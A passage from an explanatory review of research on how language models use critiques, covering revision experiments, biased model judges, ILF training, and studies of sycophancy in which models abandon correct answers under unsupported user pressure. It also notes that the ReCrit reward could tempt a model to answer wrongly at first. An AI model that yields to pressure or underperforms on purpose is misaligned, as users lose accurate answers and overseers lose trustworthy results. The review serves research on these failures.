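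Gemini's lead may be larger when the feedback is less explicit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried weaker feedback on 400 drafts. When the feedback identified the problem but not the fix, Gemini recovered 47% and Qwen 33%. When it indicated only that the answer was wrong, they recovered 25% and 20%. This fits the pattern in code repair, where small models struggled most with diagnosis. But Gemini would have missed only about 55 of these 400 errors without feedback, so its percentages are imprecise.

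### Limits of the comparison

The experiment has only two main models, so it can't show how the use of feedback changes with size. Google doesn't publish the size of Gemini 3 Flash, and the two models also differ in developer and training. Gemini had planted the errors that it later had to correct, which may have made them easier for it to find. If so, its control score is too high and its raw gain is too low.

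The paper gives two sets of scores for Qwen on the planted errors. Its text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, as in the table above, while its own tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. Qwen's recovered share is 61% with the first set and 62% with the second, so the comparison with Gemini hardly changes. Some of Qwen's revisions also seem to be missing. The researchers count 574 drafts that Qwen corrected only with feedback, but even the smaller of the two gains would require at least 632 such drafts out of 2,000.

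The results for real complaints depend on a much less reliable judge. Human annotators checked samples of its decisions, and the researchers measured agreement by Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa has the same form as recovered share. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. Users often complain without giving the right answer, so the judge may have been unable to check whether a revision was correct. The gap between Gemini's 63% and Qwen's 36% is therefore weak evidence.

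A preliminary result with a third model comes closer to separating the use of feedback from general ability. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, with about 20 billion parameters, revised roughly 400 of the drafts. It corrected 48.5% without feedback, almost the same as Qwen's 49.2% in the tables. With feedback, it reached only 54.7%, a recovered share of 12% compared with Qwen's 62%. If this holds up, two models that find and fix errors about equally well on their own differ fivefold in how well they use feedback, and the larger one is worse. A formatting problem like those in MINT could also explain the result, but the paper doesn't investigate that possibility.

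### Judges that overlook the correction

Many experiments on open-ended tasks have a model choose the better of two revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that this method can hide the benefit of feedback. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each revision made with feedback to the one made without it. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of the planted errors, the judge preferred the version without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version with feedback 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Yet the versions with feedback corrected more errors.

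Such a preference isn't always a mistake, because both revisions may have corrected the error and one may be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback corrected the error and the other did not.

| Cases where only the revision with feedback was correct | Number | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
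| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% |

One likely reason is that a model has trouble recognizing corrections it couldn't have made unaided. To test this, Gemini 3 Flash was used to judge Qwen's revisions. It preferred the correct revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback.

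The judge also seems to have rewarded changes to tone and layout, which models made more often without feedback. In a further test, the researchers took revisions that still contained the error and had Gemini 3 Flash revise them again, with and without feedback. In 123 cases, only the new revision with feedback corrected the error, but the judge preferred it just 34.2% of the time.

This bias could distort a comparison between model sizes. A stronger reviser leaves errors that are harder for a judge to detect, so the judge misses more of the improvement from feedback. A benchmark that used such comparisons could make feedback appear to help small models and harm large ones, even if it helps both.

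### Reasoning models over 20 rounds

Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, report that models with higher starting scores improve more, which seems to contradict the finding that weaker models benefit more from feedback. They tested eight reasoning models but name only seven, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model answered the same question up to 20 times and could see all its earlier attempts. It received no feedback (the control), its own comments on each attempt, or an outside signal, which was test results for code and a verdict of right or wrong for other questions.

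According to the paper, the models' own comments improved scores by an average of 5.6% over the control, and outside signals improved them by 11.1%. But in the paper's table of average scores on six tests, the gains are 4.6 and 12.5 percentage points. The 12.5-point gain includes a score of 99.5% on GPQA, where a model can find the answer by eliminating rejected options. Without GPQA, the gains are 5.3 and 11.1 points. All these figures use each model's best round out of 20, which a user couldn't identify without knowing the answers.

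Tu and colleagues compared models by what they call improving capability, the share recovered between a model's first score and its best. They calculated it from the runs in which models commented on their own work, then correlated it with the first score on each test. The correlations were 0.97 and 0.83 on two coding tests but only 0.33 and 0.24 on two mathematics tests, and averaged 0.50 across five tests. With eight models, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance, so the evidence is convincing only for code.

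The choice of measure explains most of the apparent contradiction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude from raw gains that the small model benefits more, but the stronger model has the higher recovered share in their data too.

The two results still don't confirm each other, because Tu and colleagues measure a mixture of abilities. Each model revised its own drafts using its own comments, so a stronger model probably also had better comments. Changing the critic made a clear difference in one test on olympiad mathematics, where GPT-5 reached 74.5% with comments from the weaker GPT-5 mini, compared with 82.8% when it learned only whether each answer was right. Comments also can't supply missing knowledge. On questions that require searching a collection of documents, most models did worse with their own comments than with none.

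The study also measures recovered shares from the first attempt rather than from the control, so retries alone can produce a positive correlation. Suppose a model keeps its right answers and tries the others once more, with the same chance of success on every question. A model that starts at 20% reaches 36%, recovering 20% of what was missing, and one that starts at 90% reaches 99%, recovering 90%. The recovered share equals the starting score, although neither model has used feedback. The effect would be weaker in real models, which don't always recognize their right answers.

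Tu and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify 6,630 cases in which a wrong answer became right. It attributed 47.7% of them to feedback. In the others, the model being tested had found the mistake itself, reread the instructions or changed its answer for no clear reason. GPT-5's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 100 cases (kappa = 0.77).

### A design that would separate the two abilities

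Even with shared drafts, a strong model can ignore the draft and solve the problem from scratch. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, measured how much this contributes to the gains from revision. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3% of the questions correctly, and a stronger Gemini Flash model raised this to 87.4% by revising its answers. But Gemini scored 89.9% when it answered the questions directly and 90.4% when it revised an empty placeholder. The 54-point improvement came from Gemini's own ability, and the weaker model's drafts added nothing. On programming problems, the stronger models did worse when they revised the weaker models' programs than when they started from an empty piece of code.

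These experiments involve no critiques, but the same control would be useful in tests that plant errors in drafts. A model that rarely makes the planted mistake when answering from scratch may correct the draft without using the feedback.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment needed. In one of its tasks, a model has to write a text with an exact number of words that includes certain phrases. A program reports how many words to add or remove and which phrases are missing, and the model can revise the text up to eight times. The feedback is always correct and complete. Each figure in the table covers about 480 texts.

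| Model | First draft | After up to eight revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 88.1% |

All these models start near zero, so raw gain and recovered share are almost the same, and it matters little which is used. Scores rise with size in both families, without an obvious threshold. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama does far better than a Qwen model four times its size. Differences between the drafts they revised don't explain this gap, because when both revised drafts by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and the larger Qwen 15.8%.

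Training seems to matter a great deal. In a separate test, Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked models to make a single change to the length of fixed texts. Instruction tuning raised the share of edits in the right direction from 31% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 39% to 47% for Qwen3 8B. The tuned Qwen model left the word count unchanged about half the time.

This task doesn't fully separate the use of feedback from general ability either. Adding exactly 17 words is difficult even for a model that understands the request, and the main experiment has no control that withholds the report. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two leading models of 2026, succeeded at least 99% of the time, but they may just be better at counting words.

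A better test would combine the strengths of these studies. Models of several sizes from one family, such as Qwen3, would revise the same drafts, each containing one planted error. The researchers would first give each model the exact edit, such as "replace numpy with pandas", and keep only the errors that every model could then repair. They would also run two controls, one with no critique and one with a critique of a different draft, as in the code repair experiment with shuffled critiques. The critiques would range from a full explanation to a bare statement that something is wrong.

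The main comparison would use errors that every model leaves uncorrected without a critique, so all models would start near zero on errors they are able to fix. If larger models corrected more of these errors when given critiques, the difference would lie in how well they turn a critique into the right edit. The researchers would need to select the errors in one set of control runs and measure the starting scores in another, because a model that misses an error once by chance may correct it on the next try without feedback.

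## Wrong critiques: whether models tell valid criticism from invalid

Tests such as Feedback Friction, where the critic comments only on wrong answers, can't show whether a model recognizes valid criticism or just changes whatever a user objects to. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right, and picks another option at random whenever a user calls its answer wrong. It will correct a third of its wrong answers, which looks like some skill at using feedback. But if the user objects to its right answers too, it will abandon them all, and its accuracy will fall to about 7%. GPT-3 made this kind of mistake in Akyürek and colleagues' experiment when it spoiled a correctly sorted list.

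Measuring whether a model can tell valid criticism from invalid requires two rates. The *rescue rate*, *r*, is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects after a critique. The *abandonment rate*, *a*, is the share of initially right answers that it changes to wrong ones after a critique. A model that recognizes valid criticism has a high rescue rate and a low abandonment rate. If both rates are high, the model may just be giving in, and if both are low, it is ignoring the critiques.

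Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, define stricter versions of the two rates that specify what the user provides:

rational updating = wrong first answers corrected after evidence / all wrong first answers

unsupported yielding = right first answers lost after pressure / all right first answers

Pressure here means disagreement without any new information.

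### Evidence and pressure

Ma and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), claims to verify (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). The user applies pressure by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether the model is sure. The user provides evidence in a reference note, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article or, for algebra, a written solution. In one example, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, reads a note about Max Bruch's concerto, and changes its answer to Bruch.

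The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Model | First answers right | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers corrected with a note | Corrected when the user presents the note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.6% | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.9% | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

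Only Qwen3 responded much more to evidence than to pressure. The two Llamas gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even though the notes supported the right answer. All four models corrected fewer answers when the user introduced the same note with "I think", yet the Llamas usually accepted a wrong answer when the user merely suggested it.

The evidence in this experiment was always sound. A detailed, well-written argument for a wrong answer would be a harder test, and the results don't show how often these models would accept one.

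### Training a model to resist pressure

Developers who want less sycophancy might train a model to keep its right answers when users push back. Ma and colleagues tested whether this also makes the model less willing to correct its wrong answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. They used one set of pairs to teach the model to keep a right answer under pressure, a second to teach it to correct a wrong answer after evidence, and a third that combined the two.

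These are the changes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, in percentage points:

| | Trained to resist: yielding | Trained to resist: updating | Trained on both: yielding | Trained on both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The effect of resistance training depended on the dataset. On EX-FEVER, the Llama model lost most of its ability to learn from evidence, while on PopQA it improved in both respects. The loss probably occurred because every example in this training rewards the model for keeping its first answer, so it can do well by never changing it.

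Resistance training reduced yielding in the two Llamas and Gemma on all four datasets. In nine of these 12 combinations of model and dataset, updating also fell on at least one of its two measures, sometimes by as little as 1.2 points. With Qwen3, yielding rose on all four datasets. Qwen3 had rarely yielded before training, so its own behaviour may have provided few useful examples to train on.

Training on both goals improved both rates in 9 of the 16 combinations, so the goals often conflict, but not always. The conflict is worst when the training data include only one kind of case.

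Ma and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating, depending on the model. Pressure and evidence also changed a model's internal activity in similar ways on average, with a cosine similarity of around 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones). They conclude that the two behaviours share internal mechanisms, which would explain why suppressing one often weakens the other.

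Some of this overlap may come from the method. Both measurements compare conversations with and without a second message, so they include the effect of receiving any second message at all. A neutral second message would have been a better baseline. The researchers tried to separate the two directions and adjust the models' activity along each. This increased the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36.

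### Telling a chemistry model that it is wrong

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) gave their model the same message whether its answer was right or wrong, so it could tell the two cases apart only by checking its work. The model, Resonance-8B, predicts the product of a chemical reaction. They trained it from Qwen3-8B in three stages, first on explanations by a larger model, Kimi K3, then on its own correct answers, and finally on pairs of its own right and wrong answers, using DPO.

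The model answered 5,000 test questions. The researchers then told it that each answer was incorrect, even when it was right, and asked it to find the mistake. It could see its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. After each of the three stages of training, it abandoned 31.0%, 21.5% and 32.3% of its right answers, respectively, and corrected 6.3%, 6.0% and 6.4% of its wrong ones.

The next table compares this message with others for the fully trained model, which got 41.6% of its first answers right.

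| Second message | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers rescued | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to review the answer | 3.6% | 1.8% | 33% |
| There may be an issue with the answer | 11.7% | 3.9% | 25% |
| The answer is incorrect | 32.3% | 6.4% | 17% |
| An evaluator marked it as incorrect | 30.1% | 5.8% | 16% |
| The answer is correct | 2.6% | 1.7% | 40% |
| None: a fresh attempt at the question | 25.1% | 17.4% | 41% |

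Having the model start again corrected almost three times as many wrong answers as telling it that its answer was incorrect. The model could often find the right product on a fresh attempt, but when told of a mistake, it mostly gave up right answers and corrected few wrong ones. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that it treats criticism as an instruction to change its answer rather than as evidence to weigh.

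### When does a critique pay off?

Suppose a model starts with accuracy *p*, and a user calls every answer wrong. The model keeps a share 1 − *a* of its right answers and rescues a share *r* of its wrong ones, so its new accuracy is

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

This is higher than *p* only if the rescued answers outnumber the abandoned ones, which means that (1 − *p*)*r* > *pa*. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

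*p* < *r* / (*a* + *r*)

The chemistry model's break-even points after the three stages of training were about 17%, 22% and 17%. Its accuracy was higher each time, at 29%, 39% and 42%, so the message lowered accuracy at every stage. The fully trained model first answers 416 of 1,000 questions correctly. If a user then calls every answer wrong, it changes 134 of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 37 of the others, leaving 319 correct.

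If the formula is right, the break-even point for the fresh attempts should equal the model's accuracy, because answering again at random should leave accuracy unchanged on average. The two are almost the same (41% and 41.6%).

People object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. The formula still works if *p* is the share of right answers among those the user objects to. The user's objections then have to be correct more than *a* / (*a* + *r*) of the time, which for this model is 78% to 83%, depending on the stage. A user who was right about three objections in four would still make the model's answers worse on average. These rates also depend on the message, and a critique that explained the chemical mistake might lead the model to correct many more answers, but the experiment did not include one.

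According to the formula, the model's greater accuracy accounts for most of the increase behind the claim that training makes it more fragile. Compared with the neutral review, being told that it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points after the first stage and 9.2 after the last. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. With the first stage's rates and the last stage's starting accuracy, the drop would already have been 7.6 points. The final DPO stage may still have made the model more fragile, because its abandonment rate rose from 21.5% to 32.3% between the second and third stages, though Aneesh and colleagues trained each version only once.

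The researchers suspect that the model never learned when and how to revise. Before this training, Qwen3-8B used phrases such as "wait" in every chain of thought. Only 11% of the Kimi K3 explanations it was trained on included any such phrases, and afterward it used them in 13% to 15% of its answers. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training the model on examples of revision. When they prompted the model to consider alternatives, it used more of these phrases without becoming more accurate.

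### Size and reasoning training

Early studies suggested that size might make this problem worse. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to training on human preferences. However, agreeing with an opinion differs from abandoning a right answer, and both studies used models that are now several generations old.

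Newer comparisons across model sizes show no clear trend. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llamas differed by about 3 points in both yielding and updating. Models of the same size differed much more. The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 70.5% of its right answers under pressure, while the Qwen3 model of that size lost 17.1%.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, tested Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. They also tested Qwen3-max, a much larger model from the previous generation. After each answer, a user objected, asked the model to verify its reasoning, or approved, without giving any information about the subject. Xu and colleagues report changes as shares of all questions, but their percentages imply these counts:

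| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 9 of 248 (3.6%) | 2 of 374 (0.5%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17 of 285 (6.0%) | 18 of 337 (5.3%) |
| Qwen3-max | 16 of 365 (4.4%) | 16 of 257 (6.2%) |

The 9-billion-parameter model corrected more wrong answers than the smaller one, but their rates of abandoning right answers are too close to tell apart with so few cases. Averages also hide differences between subjects. In biology, Qwen3-max abandoned 12 of its 88 right answers, or 14%. The paper's text reports this as 7% of the right answers, but 7% is the share of all questions.

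These rates are far lower than those in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where the user always suggested a specific wrong answer. A model's abandonment rate therefore can't be compared across studies that use different messages.

None of these experiments compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning version of itself, so they can't show how reasoning training affects either rate. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, argue that "reasoning-heavy" models resist a bare challenge but respond to a critique of their reasoning. They tested six models on 1,360 questions about cause and effect, designed so that mistaking a correlation for a cause leads to the wrong answer. When a model answered incorrectly, they either asked "Are you sure?" or criticized its causal reasoning, for example by pointing out an overlooked common cause.

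| Model | First answers right | Rescued after "Are you sure?" | Rescued after a causal critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.9% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (12 wrong answers) | 98.5% | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.3% | 24.5% | 77.6% |

Chang and Geng call GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 stubborn, and suggest the problem grows with capability. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4 Turbo came out in 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy but corrected every mistake when asked if it was sure. The results also vary widely between tests. GPT-4 Turbo's rescue rate after "Are you sure?" was 5.2% on a larger set of questions and 52.9% in a comparison with other methods. GPT-5.2's rate was 52.6%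 on the larger set, more than twice the rate in the table.

GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?", almost as high a share as the wrong answers it corrected. At these rates, its accuracy would fall from 96.3% to about 78% if users asked the question after every answer. The abandonment rate is imprecise, since it was only 4 out of 49 in another run, but even at that rate accuracy would fall to about 89%. For the other models, a rescue rate of 90% is impressive only if they also keep their right answers when asked the same question.

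The causal critiques had an unfair advantage in the main comparison because they also told the model that its answer was wrong. When Chang and Geng removed that statement and had another model write the critique without seeing the correct answer, GPT-4 Turbo's rescue rate was 55.9%, compared with 34.5% for a similar critique without causal terms. Neither GPT-4 Turbo nor GPT-5.2 abandoned a right answer in about 300 tests of these critiques, whereas they abandoned 10% to 31% of right answers when the statement was included.

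This is the most encouraging result on whether models can tell valid criticism from invalid. The two models could consider an objection to their reasoning and keep their right answers, as long as nobody told them they were wrong. The details of the objection may matter less than the paper's main claim implies. On the larger set of questions, GPT-4 Turbo rescued 58.7% with a causal critique and 52.8% with an equally long one without causal terms, while GPT-5.2 did slightly better without the causal terms.

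### Rewarding a model for keeping right answers

Xu and colleagues tried to improve both rates with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training of this kind rewards a right final answer, regardless of how the model reached it. Their method, ReCrit, bases the reward on both the first answer and the second:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
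| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

A model whose first answer is right gets 1.6 more reward for keeping it than for abandoning it, while a model whose first answer is wrong gets 1.1 more for correcting it than for staying wrong. An uncertain model should therefore keep its first answer unless it thinks another is about one and a half times as likely to be right.

The reward could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong, because correcting a wrong answer is rewarded more than being right both times. Xu and colleagues wanted to change how the model responds to feedback, so the training mainly adjusts the second answer, which probably also weakens this incentive. The results show little sign of the problem. First answers became slightly less accurate in the 4-billion-parameter model but slightly more accurate in the larger one.

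Training with the full system raised average accuracy after the user's message from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. The best alternative method, which adds written critiques to ordinary reinforcement learning, reached 41.7% and 48.9%. The full system also made the models abandon right answers more often, from 3.6% to 13.8% for the smaller model and from 6.0% to 9.5% for the larger one. Accuracy still improved because the rate at which they corrected wrong answers rose much more, from 0.5% to 31.7% and from 5.3% to 25.6%.

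Xu and colleagues added the parts of the system to the 9-billion-parameter model one at a time, which helps explain this. The rates below come from their average scores.

| System | Accuracy after the user's message | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.4% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 45.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Reward for the change between answers | 50.1% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
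| With the weights adjusted | 51.2% | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 53.0% | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| With a separate model to choose the final answer | 55.6% | 9.8% | 25.4% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answer more often in both directions, with no overall benefit. The ReCrit reward and its adjustments cut the abandonment rate by more than a third and tripled the rescue rate. This is better evidence that one model can improve on both measures than the joint training in Ma and colleagues' experiment, though it covers a single model and about 620 questions.

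The last step reversed the improvement in abandonment. It adds a second model of the same size, fine-tuned on questions from the same fields. This model reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. The first answers don't go through this step, so some of the apparent rescues may come from the second model solving the question itself. The 53.0% in the row above is a fairer measure of what the training achieved, and it still beats the alternative methods.

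ReCrit trains models to recheck their work when prompted, which is only part of using a critique. In one example, a model is asked how a shrub population grows on mobile dunes. It first relies on a general rule that survival matters most in harsh places. The user then asks it to verify its reasoning, without pointing to a mistake, and it correctly changes its answer to say that the shrub spreads mainly by cloning itself. A model can succeed at this task without reading the user's message closely, so the training may not help when a user explains a real error in detail or argues convincingly that a correct answer is wrong.

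## Training models to use feedback, and the size that language-feedback methods need

ReCrit trains a model to respond better when a user questions its answer. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), the method that led to the claim of a size threshold, instead aims to improve the model's first answers so that people no longer have to criticize them. It uses critiques and revisions only to produce training data.

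### How ILF turns critiques into training data

In the 2023 version by Scheurer and colleagues, one round of ILF has five steps:

1. The model writes a draft, such as a summary of a Reddit post.
2. A person writes a critique of the draft.
3. A reviser, which can be the same model or another one, reads the post, the draft and the critique and writes several revisions.
4. A selector picks the revision that best incorporates the critique.
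5. Fine-tuning teaches the original model to write the chosen revision when it sees only the post.

In the example of the sister's loan, the model would learn to mention the old debt after reading only the woman's post, not the draft or the critique. After training on many such examples, it should include facts of this kind by itself. The developers can then collect critiques of its new drafts and repeat the process.

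The theory behind ILF depends on a capable reviser. Ideally, the model would train on texts *x* drawn from a distribution that favours quality:

*p*\*(*x*) ∝ exp(β*R*(*x*))

*R* measures quality, and β sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so ILF samples from the reviser instead. To correct for the difference, it should weight each revision by *p*\*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), where *q*(*x*) is the probability that drafting, criticizing and revising produce that text. Scheurer and colleagues can't calculate *q*, so they treat it as constant, assuming that good human critiques make all the revisions about equally good. They also make β so large that only the highest-scoring revision counts.

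That assumption fails if the reviser can't use critiques. If the reviser copies the drafts, ILF trains the model on its own drafts, and if it garbles them, the training data is worse than the drafts. Either way, the human critiques, which are the expensive part, are wasted.

### Results with 100 and 5,000 critiques

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on 100 revisions, each chosen from 20 attempts. In 2023, they used up to 5,000 critiques from paid annotators and five attempts per critique. Evaluators then compared the trained models' summaries of new posts with summaries written by people.

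| Preferred to the human summary | 2022, 100 critiques | 2023, 5,000 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 19.0% | – |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 35.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on drafts | 44.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | – | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 51.0% | 31.3% |
| ILF, best of 64 summaries | – | 50.8% |

The scores fell in 2023 partly because the human summaries improved. The earlier ones were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. Annotators wrote the later ones, and evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time.

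Fine-tuning on drafts is equivalent to ILF with a reviser that changes nothing, so comparing the two shows what the critiques added. The difference was 7 points in 2022 and 4 points in 2023. Neither difference is conclusive, because the scores have standard errors of about 5 points in 2022 and 1.7 in 2023. With only 100 of the annotators' critiques, ILF did no better than fine-tuning on drafts and worse than the instruction-tuned model. Scheurer and colleagues suspect this is because the annotators' critiques were more varied than the researchers' own.

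The last row of the table adds a second kind of feedback, annotators' choices between pairs of summaries. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on these choices picked the best of 64 summaries by the ILF model. The result was about as good as the annotators' own summaries, but much of the improvement came from the selection. When the same model picked from 64 summaries by the instruction-tuned GPT-3, which had no ILF training, the chosen summaries beat those of every fine-tuned model, including ILF alone.

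ILF also scored slightly higher than fine-tuning on human summaries, even though the human summaries were better than the revisions. The revisions may be easier to learn from because they were closer to what GPT-3 might have written. GPT-3 predicted the wording of the revisions with less error than that of the human summaries.

### How far repeated sampling can help a weak reviser

ILF uses only one of the reviser's attempts, so the reviser doesn't have to be reliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

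1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table applies this formula to the untuned GPT-3 models' scores on the word-removal test.

| | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 1.7% | 8.2% | 38.5% |
| At least one of 5 succeeds | 8% | 35% | 91% |
| At least one of 20 succeeds | 29% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| Correct revisions among those a fallible selector accepts | 13% | 45% | 85% |

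A perfect selector would always find a correct revision if there was one, and would discard the critique if there was none. With 20 attempts per critique, collecting 100 correct revisions would take about 345 critiques with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 122 with the 6.7-billion-parameter model and 100 with the largest. ILF would then still be possible with a small reviser, though it would need more critiques, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers dropped would have been nearly as useful as the one they kept.

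These figures are optimistic, because a model that fails on a hard sentence is likely to fail on it again. The word-removal scores also come from each model's most probable answer. ILF needs more random attempts to get variety, and those may succeed less often.

The last row assumes a selector that accepts 90% of correct revisions and 10% of faulty ones. Most of the revisions it accepts from the 1.3-billion-parameter model are still faulty, because that model produces far more faulty revisions than correct ones. A weak reviser therefore needs a much better selector than a strong reviser does.

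The real selectors were weak. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested how often evaluators preferred the selected revision to one chosen at random from the five:

| Selector | Preferred to a random choice |
|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings to the critique | 48.3% |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 as judge | 56.0% |
| Longest revision | 65.0% |

Each of these figures has a standard error of about 3 points. A perfect selector would score only about 90%, because a random choice also picks the best of the five revisions a fifth of the time, and those cases count as ties. The embedding method, which the researchers had used in 2022, did no better than chance on the annotators' critiques. The judge, which estimated the probability that a revision had improved the draft as the critique asked, closed only 15% of the gap between chance and perfect selection.

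Choosing the longest revision worked better than either method, perhaps because many critiques of summaries ask for missing facts. But this rule would be useless for a critique that asks for a cut, and Scheurer and colleagues chose the judge as the more general method. The judge had 175 billion parameters, so a developer with only small models would probably have both a worse selector and a worse reviser.

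### Fine-tuning or borrowing a reviser

Unit tests are a much better selector, so ILF is more promising for small models when the task is writing code. Chen and colleagues tried this with the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to revise programs, using 44 failed programs, each paired with a critique and an annotator's correction that changed as little of the code as possible.

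They then tested this reviser on 128 other problems that CodeGen-Mono had failed 30 times. It succeeded in 19% of single attempts and on 47% of the problems within ten attempts, compared with 2.0% and 13.8% before fine-tuning. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better use of critiques, because they report the control with shuffled critiques only for the original model. Practice on corrected programs may also have improved the reviser's general programming ability. Its success rate still fell as critiques covered more bugs.

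These results also show how much the sampling formula can overestimate success. If every problem had the same 19% chance of success, the reviser would solve 88% of them within ten attempts and almost all within 30. It actually solved 47% within ten and 61% within 30, because it could repair some programs easily and others hardly ever.

Even so, 30 attempts produced at least one working program for 78 problems. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of CodeGen-Mono on one working program per problem. They also fine-tuned copies on other solutions to the same problems. They then tested all the copies on 100 new problems, without critiques.

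| Programs used for fine-tuning | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Annotators' corrections | 33% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned reviser's programs (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5's revisions, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5's revisions, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

ILF raised pass@1 by 10 points, so a small model can learn to revise its own programs with modest extra training. As in the summary experiments, the model's own revisions were at least as useful for training as human-written ones. But people still have to write the first corrections, a task ILF is meant to avoid, and annotators took an average of 27 minutes per program to write a critique and a correction.

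In the last two rows of the table, a larger model, instruction-tuned GPT-3.5, wrote both the critiques and the revisions. Training on them didn't improve CodeGen-Mono's pass@1. GPT-3.5's critiques covered fewer bugs than human ones, so they may have been the problem. When the researchers used more problems and kept only the revisions that passed the tests, the results improved somewhat but stayed below those of ILF with human critiques. The experiment didn't have GPT-3.5 revise code using human critiques, which would be a fairer test of whether a larger reviser helps.

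Borrowing also has an obvious limit. It can help a small model, but the developer of the largest model has nothing larger to borrow.

### Training on conversations with a teacher

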